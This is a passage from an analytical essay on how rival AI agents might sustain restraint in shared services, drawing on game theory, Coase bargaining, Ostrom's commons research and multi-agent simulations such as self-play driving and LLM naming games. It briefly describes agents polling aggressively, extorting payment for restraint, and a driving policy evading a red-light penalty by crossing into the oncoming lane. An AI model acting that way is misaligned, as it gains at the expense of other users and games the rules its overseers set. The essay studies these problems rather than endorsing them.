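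A community can respond by treating newcomers badly. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate while established players sometimes exploit them. This makes starting over unpleasant, which gives players a reason to protect their reputations. It is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where identities are free and players occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers would not need to be mistreated if everyone agreed to defect forever after a single defection, but then one player's mistake would end all cooperation.

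The dues lower each player's lifetime payoff by about half a unit, in a game where mutual cooperation earns 1 per round. That is about 5% of the total if players stay for ten rounds on average and 14% if they stay for four. A program launched for a single task might always be a newcomer, which is a reason to attach the record to its principal instead.

Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, but a fee large enough to deter a rich player may keep out a poor one. Large companies and individual travellers differ in wealth in this way. Their preferred solution is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, then uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to sign a pseudonym it cannot read. It refuses to sign a second pseudonym for the same applicant in the same market. Others can then see the applicant's whole record in that market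 without learning who the applicant is. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to apply this limit to each principal rather than each program, since a company can easily start a thousand copies of a program.

### When the victim cannot hit back

An agent whose traveller has paid for priority access still gains 2 by polling aggressively and leaves the standard traveller 3 worse off. Because it faces no retaliation, no value of δ makes it hold back.

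The victim can still offer money. If the standard traveller pays 2.5 per meeting for restraint, the priority traveller gets 2.5 instead of 2 and the standard traveller loses 2.5 instead of 3. Any payment between 2 and 3 makes both better off. If the standard traveller had a right to undisturbed service, the priority traveller would have to pay at least 3 for permission to gain 2, and so would not buy it. The priority traveller's agent holds back in both cases, and the right affects only whether the standard traveller has to pay for that restraint.

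The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. Coase saw the problem as reciprocal, because protecting the farmer harms the cattle-raiser. In one variant, farming a strip of land would earn the farmer $2, but the cattle would do $3 of damage there. A cattle-raiser who is liable for the damage can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the strip uncultivated. Economists later summed up the argument as the Coase theorem: if entitlements are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the entitlement. That outcome may still include the harm. If aggressive polling were worth 4 to the priority traveller, the victim would not be willing to pay enough to stop it.

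The theorem's standard version also assumes that both sides know what each action is worth to them. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. An "upstream" player repeatedly chooses an action that also affects a "downstream" player, and both learn the values of the actions by trial and error. Without payments, the upstream player learns to do what is best for itself. When this differs from what is best for the two together, their combined loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

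The downstream player does much better if it can offer payments. For each action, it searches for the lowest payment the upstream player will accept, keeping each offer in place for many rounds. In the polling example, a victim that knows only that the price lies between 0 and 3 might have an offer of 1.5 refused, 2.25 accepted and 1.875 refused, narrowing the range around 2. It then adds a small margin and learns which action is worth paying for. If both players use a standard learning algorithm, their combined loss over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The average loss per round approaches zero slowly, since cutting this bound tenfold takes about ten thousand times as many rounds.

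This result depends on the upstream player accepting any offer that beats its alternatives, apart from errors while it learns. A shrewder agent could refuse an offer of 2.25 to make the search settle closer to 3. Scheid and colleagues also leave open the case of more than two players.

### What can spoil the bargain

Paying for restraint requires the parties to agree on who has to pay. If both travellers believe they have a right to the service's capacity, each may wait for the other to pay. The operator could settle this in its terms of use, but a rule about accounts might not cover how much delay one user may cause another.

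A deal is also worthwhile only if arranging and checking it costs less than the joint gain from restraint, which is just 1 per meeting. Software can exchange offers cheaply, and researchers have begun to test contracts between LLM agents, but the buyer still needs to know whether the seller held back. A priority agent that takes the 2.5 and polls anyway gains another 2. The agreement therefore needs either an outside enforcer or enough future business to make cheating unprofitable.

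*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models rival firms that can replace workers with AI. A firm that does so keeps all of the cost saving, but the laid-off workers buy less from every firm, so most of the lost revenue falls on its rivals. For one illustrative set of values, firms in a very competitive market automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would be self-enforcing, and that only a tax on automation would correct the problem. But the firms in their model choose only once, all at the same time. Firms that expected to meet again could punish one that broke an agreement, subject to the conditions on patience and attribution derived above.

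Bargaining becomes harder as the number of victims grows. If the loss of 3 falls on thirty travellers at 0.1 each, at least twenty of them must contribute to raise the 2 that the priority traveller requires. Each would prefer the others to pay. Wolitzky describes a related theorem by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite. When a large population shares a benefit and only the members know what it is worth to them, voluntary funding fails unless even those who care least would pay an equal share of the cost. A few travellers who barely notice the delay, or who can plausibly claim not to notice it, could therefore prevent the deal.

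Payments can also encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. Once a traveller is known to pay for quiet, someone with no interest in the seats can threaten to poll the service unless they are paid up to 3. The economist Stanislaw Wellisz raised this objection to Coase's argument in 1964. In *‘A magnificent business prospect...’*, Medema (2015) uses the ensuing debate about extortion to show that the Coase theorem had no settled meaning in the 1970s, because its content depended on the assumptions economists built into their models.

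One such assumption is that the victim believes the threat. If polling would cost the extortionist 0.5 and bring it no seats, it would lose by carrying out the threat, so a victim that meets it only once could reasonably ignore the threat. But the extortionist could bind itself in the way Schelling described, by running a program that visibly polls at full speed unless someone pays. If it expects to meet many victims, it may also accept a few losses to build a reputation for carrying out its threats. Even an agent with a real use for the seats has a reason to poll more than it needs to, because victims will pay more to stop a larger nuisance.

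If the victims held the entitlement, the extortionist would have nothing to sell. But an idle user could then open an account on the service just to be paid for tolerating delays. To distinguish extortion from ordinary side effects, the operator would need to know how an agent would have behaved if nobody could pay it. The operator could compare the agent's traffic before and after payments became possible, but an agent that arrived later would have no earlier traffic to compare.

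## What human commons show

In theory, self-interested parties can sustain restraint under the right conditions, but they can also stay stuck in mutual harm. Evidence of what real rivals do comes mainly from people who share fishing grounds, pastures, forests and irrigation canals. These are *common-pool resources*, which are hard to fence off and leave less for others when one user takes some. The best-known study of them is *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. One of its chapters, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, also includes bridges, parking garages and the processor time of a shared computer, so the capacity of the booking service qualifies too. Overfishing can destroy the stock that produces next year's fish, whereas the service can answer another sixty requests in the next minute.

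Many scholars once expected users to ruin any shared resource unless a government took control of it or divided it into private property. The biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons" describes herders on an open pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) questioned the assumption that herders cannot change the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, the district attorney sets the terms, but people who share a pasture can often meet and agree on new ones.

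### A fishery in Turkey

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers worked the inshore waters of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. They fought over the best spots, sometimes violently, and boats that set their nets too close together cut off each other's fish. Half of the fishers belonged to a local cooperative, whose members began trying out ways to share the spots. After more than ten years of trial and error, they had arrived at these rules:

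- Every September, the fishers list everyone who has a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative. They also list the usable spots, which are far enough apart that a net at one does not block fish from the next.
- They draw lots for their starting spots.
- Each boat moves one spot to the east every day until January. From January to May, when the fish migrate back, it moves one spot to the west.

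Every boat therefore gets the same chance at the best spots. When boats outnumber spots, some fishers draw no spot and wait to rotate in. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file last updated in 2025, lists 37 boats and 34 spots for 1983.

The fishers enforce the rules themselves with little effort. Whoever has a good spot that day is sure to be there in the morning, so an intruder meets the person with the most reason to object. The other fishers back the rightful holder because they want the same support when their own turn comes. Ostrom reports that the fishers easily settled the few violations in the local coffeehouse. They deposit a signed copy of the list with the mayor and the local police, but according to SES Library the agreement is not legally binding. Fishers who break it risk social sanctions or exclusion from future lotteries.

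In game-theoretic terms, the lottery is the signal for who insists and who yields, and the rotation keeps any boat from having a permanent advantage. An intruder can expect a clash, so waiting is usually the better choice. Alanya is therefore better evidence about harms that both sides want to avoid than about harms that benefit whoever causes them. The rules settle where each boat fishes but don't limit its catch. The state also had some role, since national law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements", which helped to legitimise the scheme. SES Library found no later data on the fishery, so it is unclear how long the system lasted.

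### Ostrom's principles and how they held up

Ostrom compared communities that had managed a resource for a long time with others that had failed. The successful ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles, though they had no particular set of rules in common. Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that bore on these principles. They also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two. The table gives the number of successes among the cases with and without each feature, calculated from their counts. The totals vary because many studies did not mention every feature.

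| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
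| 4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and its context | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes locally, quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. The organisation has several layers, with small groups inside larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

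Every feature went with success more often than not. For each feature, Cox and colleagues divided the number of cases that fitted this pattern by the number that contradicted it. The ratio was 11.7 for monitors who answer to the users. It was lowest for organisation in layers (2.0), clear limits to the resource and the right to organise (both 2.2), and graduated penalties (2.3). Organisation in layers was also the only feature whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

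A case from Nepal suggests why it matters whom the monitors answer to. In one forest, the villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and checked their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, and the villagers had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much timber from the second forest.

These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. One study that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that community forests in India with a guard were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. Communities that get on well may also find it easier to set up monitoring. Because of the missing data, Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, so the counts don't show which principles would still matter if the others were held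 constant.

Some critics thought the principles too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, manage with overlapping territories and negotiate access as they go. Villagers in a district of western Zimbabwe preferred spending time reaching consensus about water to punishing each other. Even these critics did not usually want a resource open to everyone.

### Neighbours who ignored the law

Fishers in Alanya had to agree on a scheme, but people can also restrain each other without drawing up rules. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County in rural California to study what happens when cattle stray onto a neighbour's land, the example behind the Coase theorem. In most of the county, known as "open range", a cattle owner was not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land. The county's elected board could make owners liable by "closing" an area. It had done so dozens of times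 since 1945, so Ellickson could examine whether the change in liability made a difference.

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) reports no evidence that the law changed how neighbours dealt with stray cattle. Nearly everyone held that owners should control their animals, whatever the law said. A neighbour who found a stray cow telephoned its owner, who was expected to fetch it promptly and apologise. If fetching it was inconvenient, the neighbour might feed it for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and not ask for payment. In most years, nobody filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall one of them making a trespass claim in twenty years.

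Owners could gain when their cattle strayed, because the cattle got free grass. This harm was kept in check because neighbours dealt with each other on many matters, including water, fences and the volunteer fire brigade, and expected to go on doing so. They kept a rough mental account of who owed whom across all these matters. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down the offer of replacement hay. He partly blamed himself for leaving the bales unfenced, but he also preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

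People who ran up too large a debt faced increasingly harsh sanctions. Neighbours gossiped first, which usually brought an apology. After that, a victim might drive the animals somewhere hard to reach or threaten to shoot them. Two people had shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime in California. The system worked badly against one large rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He had lived in the county for about ten years and cared little what others thought of him. Neither gossip nor a complaint to the cattlemen's association moved him. His neighbours eventually turned to the county board, and one of them sued. Ellickson found only two trespass disputes in the area in which a victim had consulted a lawyer, and in both, the people on each side were poorly integrated into local society.

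Coase's example correctly predicted that a change in liability would not affect how people used their land, but for the wrong reason. Neighbours in Shasta County ignored the law because it was too much trouble to learn and enforce, whereas in the example they bargained over their legal rights. The evidence comes mostly from interviews in one rural area, where people may have described themselves as better neighbours than they were. Still, court files and insurers supported their account that claims were rare.

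### Who benefits from the norms of a close-knit group

Ellickson (1989) generalises from this work in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, proposing that, for everyday problems, members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that maximise their joint wealth. A group is close-knit if continuing relationships give each member enough information and power to sanction the others informally. Ellickson develops the idea in terms of welfare in his book *Order without Law* (1991). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, in the book's account such a group need not be small, as long as information circulates easily and power is widely spread.

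Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries fit the description surprisingly well, even though they came from several countries and hunted in every ocean. They sailed from a few ports, and their captains visited each other at sea to exchange news and letters. Off Greenland, a whale belonged to whichever boat held it on a line, and if it broke free, anyone could take it. This rule suited the slow right whale. Sperm whales swim faster and dive deeper, so a line was more likely to break or have to be cut. Where whalers hunted them, the crew that harpooned a whale first tended to have the claim to it as long as they kept up the chase. Both rules rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and were fairly easy to apply. Ellickson admits that such explanations are less convincing when devised after the event.

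But the rules settled only who got a whale. They did not limit how many were killed, and whalers depleted one hunting ground after another. Ellickson thinks quotas would have needed worldwide monitoring and better knowledge of whale breeding, which custom could not provide. He also suggests that New England's whalers may have gained from killing quickly, before competitors from ports they could not influence entered the business. Their norms may have harmed outsiders more than they benefited the whalers.

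Ostrom's cases also cannot show that a group's rules will protect outsiders, because she confined her analysis to users who have no market power and whose actions have little effect on people outside the group. The assistants on the booking service might learn to share its capacity well among themselves and still leave little of it for people who search by hand.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

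In field cases, many conditions differ at once. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated two of them, communication and sanctions, in an experiment. Eight people at a time repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. In the version with the strongest temptation, each had 25 tokens per round. A token in the safe investment earned 5 units. The pool paid out 23X − 0.25X² units in total, where X was the number of tokens in it, and each person received a share in proportion to what they had put in. Compared with investing everything safely, the group therefore gained

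18X − 0.25X²

The group's gain reaches its maximum of 324 when X is 36, an average of 4.5 tokens per person. If everyone is putting in that average and one person adds another token, that person gains about 7.6 units and the other seven lose about 7.9 in total. At the Nash equilibrium, each person puts in 8 tokens, and the group's gain falls to 128, 39% of the maximum. When the group puts in 72 tokens, the gain is zero.

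Groups that could neither talk nor punish did worse than the equilibrium and achieved 21% of the maximum. A single discussion raised this to 55%, and a discussion before every round raised it to 73%, even though people still made their choices privately and no one outside the group enforced their promises. Other groups could not talk, but their members could pay a fee to fine someone else, and they did so often. These groups achieved 37% of the maximum before subtracting the fees and fines, but only 9% after.

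Discussion and fines worked best together. Groups that had one discussion and fines set by the experimenters reached 85%, or 67% after costs. Groups that discussed the problem and chose to adopt their own fines reached 93%, or 90% after costs. The results suggest that the power to punish does little until people have agreed on what deserves punishment, though each condition had only a few groups, and groups that choose to have fines may be more cooperative to begin with.

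Later work found that people also punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. Four people at a time decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a joint project. Each token returned 0.4 to every member, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. Each member could then punish another by giving up one token to take three away from them. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative place to 90% in the most.

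In some places, participants punished high contributors as much as low ones, which sometimes cancelled the benefit of punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who quickly learned to profit from joint investment, with students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many of whom paid to penalise people more generous than themselves. One likely motive is revenge on people whom low contributors suspect of having punished them. Punishing high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the opportunity to punish benefits a group only if the group also has strong norms of cooperation.

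### Exploiters who move on

All of these groups stayed together for a while, unlike the fishing fleets described in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006). The economist Mancur Olson had argued that a bandit who settles in one place has a reason to leave the inhabitants something to live on, while a roving bandit takes everything and moves on. Mobile fleets that supply distant markets are like roving bandits because they can strip one stretch of coast and sail to the next before the authorities respond. A small local stock may disappear before anyone notices a problem, so Berkes and colleagues argue that institutions to restrain fishing must be in place before the stock is at risk.

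Maine has examples of both patterns. Its lobster fishers belong to informal "harbor gangs" that police their own territories, while its sea urchin fishery went through a boom and bust. In the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, the marine scientist Robert Steneck, one of Berkes's co-authors, attributes the boom and bust to distant demand and a lack of local control.

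Mobile exploiters, even if they are a minority, can also undo a norm of restraint among the locals. Ostrom points out that villagers who hope their children will fish in the same waters care a good deal about future catches. If outsiders can destroy the stock whatever the villagers do, restraint no longer protects those catches, and even villagers who have held back for years have reason to take what they can now.

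### Which of these conditions AI agents meet

**Known membership.** An open website fails this condition, because anyone can send an agent there and the agents cannot tell who else is using it. A platform that bills companies for access comes closer, because its operator knows who pays. This may be the most important condition, since only 2 of 24 communities without clear membership succeeded in the cases Cox and colleagues coded. Websites could meet the condition by admitting only agents with an identifier tied to their principal, as in Friedman and Resnick's proposal. But Alanya's fishers also knew each other, whereas a platform's customer list is usually private. Rivals would need to recognise each other's agents, though not necessarily know which company is behind them.

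Monitoring could be easier in software than at sea because a server can record every request, but other users usually cannot see the record. A fisher can see whose boat is in the wrong place, whereas an assistant whose search is slow learns only that the service is busy. The operator could fix this by publishing each account's traffic, perhaps under a pseudonym, since competitors may not want to reveal how often they search. It would also matter whom the operator answers to. An operator that sells priority access profits from congestion and resembles the guards in Nepal whom the villagers did not supervise. An independent auditor chosen by the users would be closer to the arrangements that worked in human commons.

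**Graduated sanctions.** Operators can easily meet this condition by slowing an account for a minute after a first offence and an hour after a second, and later suspending it. Mild first penalties would also limit the damage from false accusations. But operators impose these rules, and the agents themselves have far fewer ways to penalise each other. Gossip deters a rancher who values the family name. It would deter a program only if the program's training or its principal made it care about losing future business. Otherwise gossip would affect it no more than it affected Frank Ellis. An agent that starts afresh for each task won't remember a warning either, so the warning has to reach the principal. Any system that lets agents report each other also needs protection against heavy users who report considerate ones. Researchers have begun to try escalating penalties on language-model agents.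 The human evidence for this condition is weaker than for membership or monitoring, so its absence may matter less.

**Easy dispute settlement.** Agents can exchange messages far more easily than people can meet in a coffeehouse, but two assistants on the same website usually have no channel between them and no authority to settle a claim, so they fail this condition unless a platform provides a message board and an arbitrator. The laboratory results suggest that such a channel would be worth having even if nothing said on it were binding, provided agents respond to discussion as people do. The mental accounts of Shasta County would be harder to reproduce. Two companies may deal with each other in a dozen ways, but an agent that buys tickets will have no record of a favour in another department unless its principal keeps a common ledger.

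**A long future together.** Whether agents meet this condition depends on whether one looks at the agent or its principal. An assistant that finds one seat and shuts down has no future on the site, and it can easily move to another, which makes it a roving bandit. A travel agency that searches the same site every day for years is more like a village fisher. In the theory, the number of meetings matters more than the time they span, and software can have thousands in an afternoon, so retaliation might work even in a short relationship. Cooperation may still break down as a relationship ends. American whalers seldom took each other to court until their industry began to decline in the 1850s. Ellickson suggests that those who broke the customs then saw little future business left to lose, though he also considers that the old rules may have suited the whales of the new hunting ground less well.

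Speed also has a drawback, because large numbers of new agents can arrive on a website within hours, and a custom that grows by trial and error may come too late. The fishers of Alanya took more than a decade to find rules that worked, even though they knew the waters well. An operator could require a deposit and return it after several months of considerate use. This would give even a newcomer something to lose, though it could shut out poorer users, as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee could.

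## Simulated populations that settle on conventions by repeated play

Simulated agents can go through far more trial and error in a few days than the fishers of Alanya did in a decade, and researchers can rerun a simulation to see whether the agents settle on the same rules again. In some simulations, the agents use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. In others, LLM agents play a simple game many times.

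How far the results apply to agents of rival principals depends on what the simulated agents share. They may share a reward, a training run or a *policy* (the function that turns an agent's observations into actions).

### Early work on road rules and punishment

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, tested whether simulated cars would develop traffic rules that nobody had programmed. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road, with small penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. The cars sensed their surroundings through a simulated laser scanner, which the researchers could make less reliable by deleting some readings.

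At a four-way crossing, the cars learned to stop and go with the traffic lights. They received the light only as one of three numbers, and the researchers had to watch each trained population to work out which number it treated as red. The light's meaning was therefore a convention, and any other assignment would have worked as well. Cars obeyed the lights more often when traffic was heavier and when their scanners were less reliable. A car on its own had no reason to stop, and a car with a clear view could sometimes cross safely on red.

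Lanes appeared under similar conditions. When there were only a few cars, they circled the middle of the crossing as if it were a roundabout, but populations of eight kept to two lanes on the right. Cars that lost 25% or 50% of their scanner readings stayed in lane more consistently, but those that lost 75% did not learn to drive well. A shared rule seems most useful to agents that cannot see enough to manage without one.

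However, these cars all used one policy, trained to maximise the sum of their rewards, so they were not rivals. A common evaluator also had access to every car's observations during training. Two competitors could not train their cars this way, although a single company could train its own fleet.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to punish. The agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those that ate it. They first learned to punish and then to avoid punishment. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's rewards further because it gave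 the agents more practice in punishing.

Each forager had its own reward, so this experiment is closer to rivalry than the driving one. But the researchers chose the taboos themselves and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. This removes the social dilemma over who takes on the burden of punishing, which was the main difficulty in Axelrod's model. The poison harmed the agent that ate it, so the important taboo protected agents from their own mistakes rather than from each other.

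### Self-play driving since 2025

Newer driving experiments use *self-play*, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. The largest, reported in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025), used one policy to control up to 150 simulated road users at a time, from pedestrians to trucks. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days.

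Each road user had a separate reward and got no credit for helping others. The reward's weights varied at random, so some drivers were penalized heavily for collisions and others lightly, some were likely to run red lights, and a rare few were willing to drive against the traffic. Drivers could not observe each other's weights or destinations. In this respect they resembled agents whose principals want different things and keep their instructions private.

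The simulated cars learned to merge in turn, get through crowded roundabouts and clear gridlock. In one test, an obstruction left only one highway lane open. Early in training the cars crashed, and later only those already near the open lane got through. After about 90 million km of practice, all of them got through reliably. When the researchers set every driver's weights to favour safety, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, though real roads are much harder than this simulation.

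The reward already included some of the rules, since it penalised collisions, running red lights and driving against the direction of the lane. The drivers mostly learned to negotiate within those rules. They also shared a policy that learned from everyone's experience, so any trick that saved one car time was available to all of them. A company that trains its cars separately can keep such an advantage until its competitors respond, and the experiment does not test whether restraint would survive under those conditions.

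Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar but smaller policy on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their reward penalised crossing on red but not failing to yield at a stop line. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. None collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars therefore had some dependable way other than the stop lines to decide who went first, perhaps based on speed and distance.

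The penalty for crossing on red applied to a line across the incoming lane. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

The cars yielded less often when failing to yield would only delay someone else. They stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, they yielded in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind. A collision harms the car too, but making a pedestrian wait does not. The pedestrians followed fixed scripts, so they could not learn to make the cars yield.

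Careful drivers could do little to protect themselves from careless ones. In 49% of the collisions, at least one car had a collision weight, which set how much its driver lost in a collision, below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs would include such a car. The other driver's weight made little difference. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had tried to make their policy less dependent on cooperation by temporarily blinding some drivers to other vehicles and making others brake without warning.

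Conventions learned through self-play can also fail with outsiders. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The resulting policy collided in 1.0% of tests with copies of itself and 2.7% of tests with recorded human drivers. It was at fault in 2.1% of the tests with human drivers. This at-fault figure is the fairer one because the recorded drivers could not react, which made some collisions unavoidable.

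Cornelisse and colleagues then fitted a simple imitation model to 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the policy during self-play for straying from it. At-fault collisions with the recorded drivers fell to 0.7%, and collisions between copies fell to 0.2%. Companies might therefore need to exchange only a little driving data to make their cars compatible. Robotaxis from different companies already share some streets, but these tests included no cars trained by a competitor, only copies of the policy, recorded humans and simple rule-based drivers.

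### The naming game

LLM agents need no training run to reach a convention, since they can adapt to a record of past encounters in their instructions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with a "naming game" that researchers had already used with people. The main version works as follows:

1. A population consists of 24 agents that run on the same model and start with no memory.
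2. The experimenters pick two agents at random. Each sees ten letters in random order, along with a record of its last five meetings, and chooses a letter.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the result to its record, and the experimenters pick another pair.

Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points given how its partner behaved. The instructions did not mention a wider population or offer any reward for agreement across it.

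If the first choices are spread evenly over the ten letters, two agents match one time in ten, and each loses 35 points per meeting on average. Once everyone uses the same letter, each agent gains 100 points at every meeting. Populations of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on one letter by round 15. A round has enough meetings for each agent to take part at least once on average. Llama-2-70B took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that chose from all 26 letters.

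The agents kept a letter that had just worked and usually dropped one that had failed. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a match in their first meeting and changed it 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If two mismatched agents both change, they swap letters and would mismatch again if they met immediately. Random pairing prevents them from getting stuck this way, and the more common letter spreads because it produces more matches.

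Populations favoured one letter even when single agents had no detectable preference, whereas in Young's model each letter would win half the time because both earn the same reward. Llama-3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but by the third meeting the share was 56.3%. It rose because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had tried M and met Q, then tried Q and met M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. One with the reverse history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Such differences accumulated until M usually became the convention, and testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed them.

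Ashery and colleagues then examined how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started with a population whose agents remembered only meetings that had used the same letter, and added agents that always chose the other one. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the established letter was the one its populations tended to favour. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

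A committed agent is like Schelling's bargainer with unchangeable instructions. It loses points at first, but if the others give in, it gets the convention it was built to use. In this game, no principal gains by choosing one letter over the other. Where a convention favours one side, as when standard accounts yield to premium ones, a company could have reason to pay for a few committed agents.

### Larger groups and restricted contacts

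A test with 24 agents may not predict what thousands will do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without querying the model at each meeting. Beyond a certain size, a population that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair and around 10,000 for another. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population they plotted to 100% in the largest.

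Interaction could even reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. Two companies using different models could therefore settle on stable conventions that clash. Flint and colleagues did not mix models, so it is unclear which convention would prevail or how many meetings would fail before one did.

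In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents only three fixed neighbours. They compared eight networks, four with short paths between all agents and four that were more centralised or clustered. They also varied whether agents remembered two, five or ten meetings. Across 432 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, agents learned to match their neighbours most of the time, but the population often kept more than one letter. Populations in the clustered networks kept more letters than those in the others.

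Longer memory did not help the agents agree. In the well-connected networks, agents that remembered two meetings matched in 99.6% of late meetings, compared with 85.2% for those that remembered ten. Old failures apparently kept influencing the agents with longer memories after their neighbours had changed their behaviour. In the clustered networks, a long memory helped each neighbourhood settle quickly, but often on a different letter from the one next to it. With ten remembered meetings, the clustered networks settled faster than the well-connected ones, after about 190 meetings compared with 615. With two, they settled more slowly, after 926 compared with 419.

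Agents that linked different neighbourhoods did worst, because their neighbours used incompatible letters. An agent that works for one company but uses many companies' websites could easily be in this position.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested how well two simple rules predicted the agents' choices. Under the first, an agent picks the letter that its partners have used most often in the meetings it remembers. Under the second, it picks the letter that has earned it the most. The first rule predicted the choices better. It is close to the rule that players follow in Young's model, which suggests that his theory may describe LLM agents fairly well when their payoffs are this simple.

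### Why these agreements cost nothing

In the naming game, both agents earn points when they choose the same letter. The reward is the same for every letter, so agreeing on M is as good for an agent as agreeing on Q. Once everyone uses M, an agent that goes back to Q loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so the convention needs no sanctions.

Agents of rival principals usually either disagree about which convention to adopt, as in the contest over the server, or can gain by breaking it, as with aggressive polling. The naming game has neither problem. One extension that Ashery and colleagues suggest, unequal payoffs, would introduce the first. To introduce the second, the experimenters would have to reward an agent more for departing from the common choice than for conforming to it.

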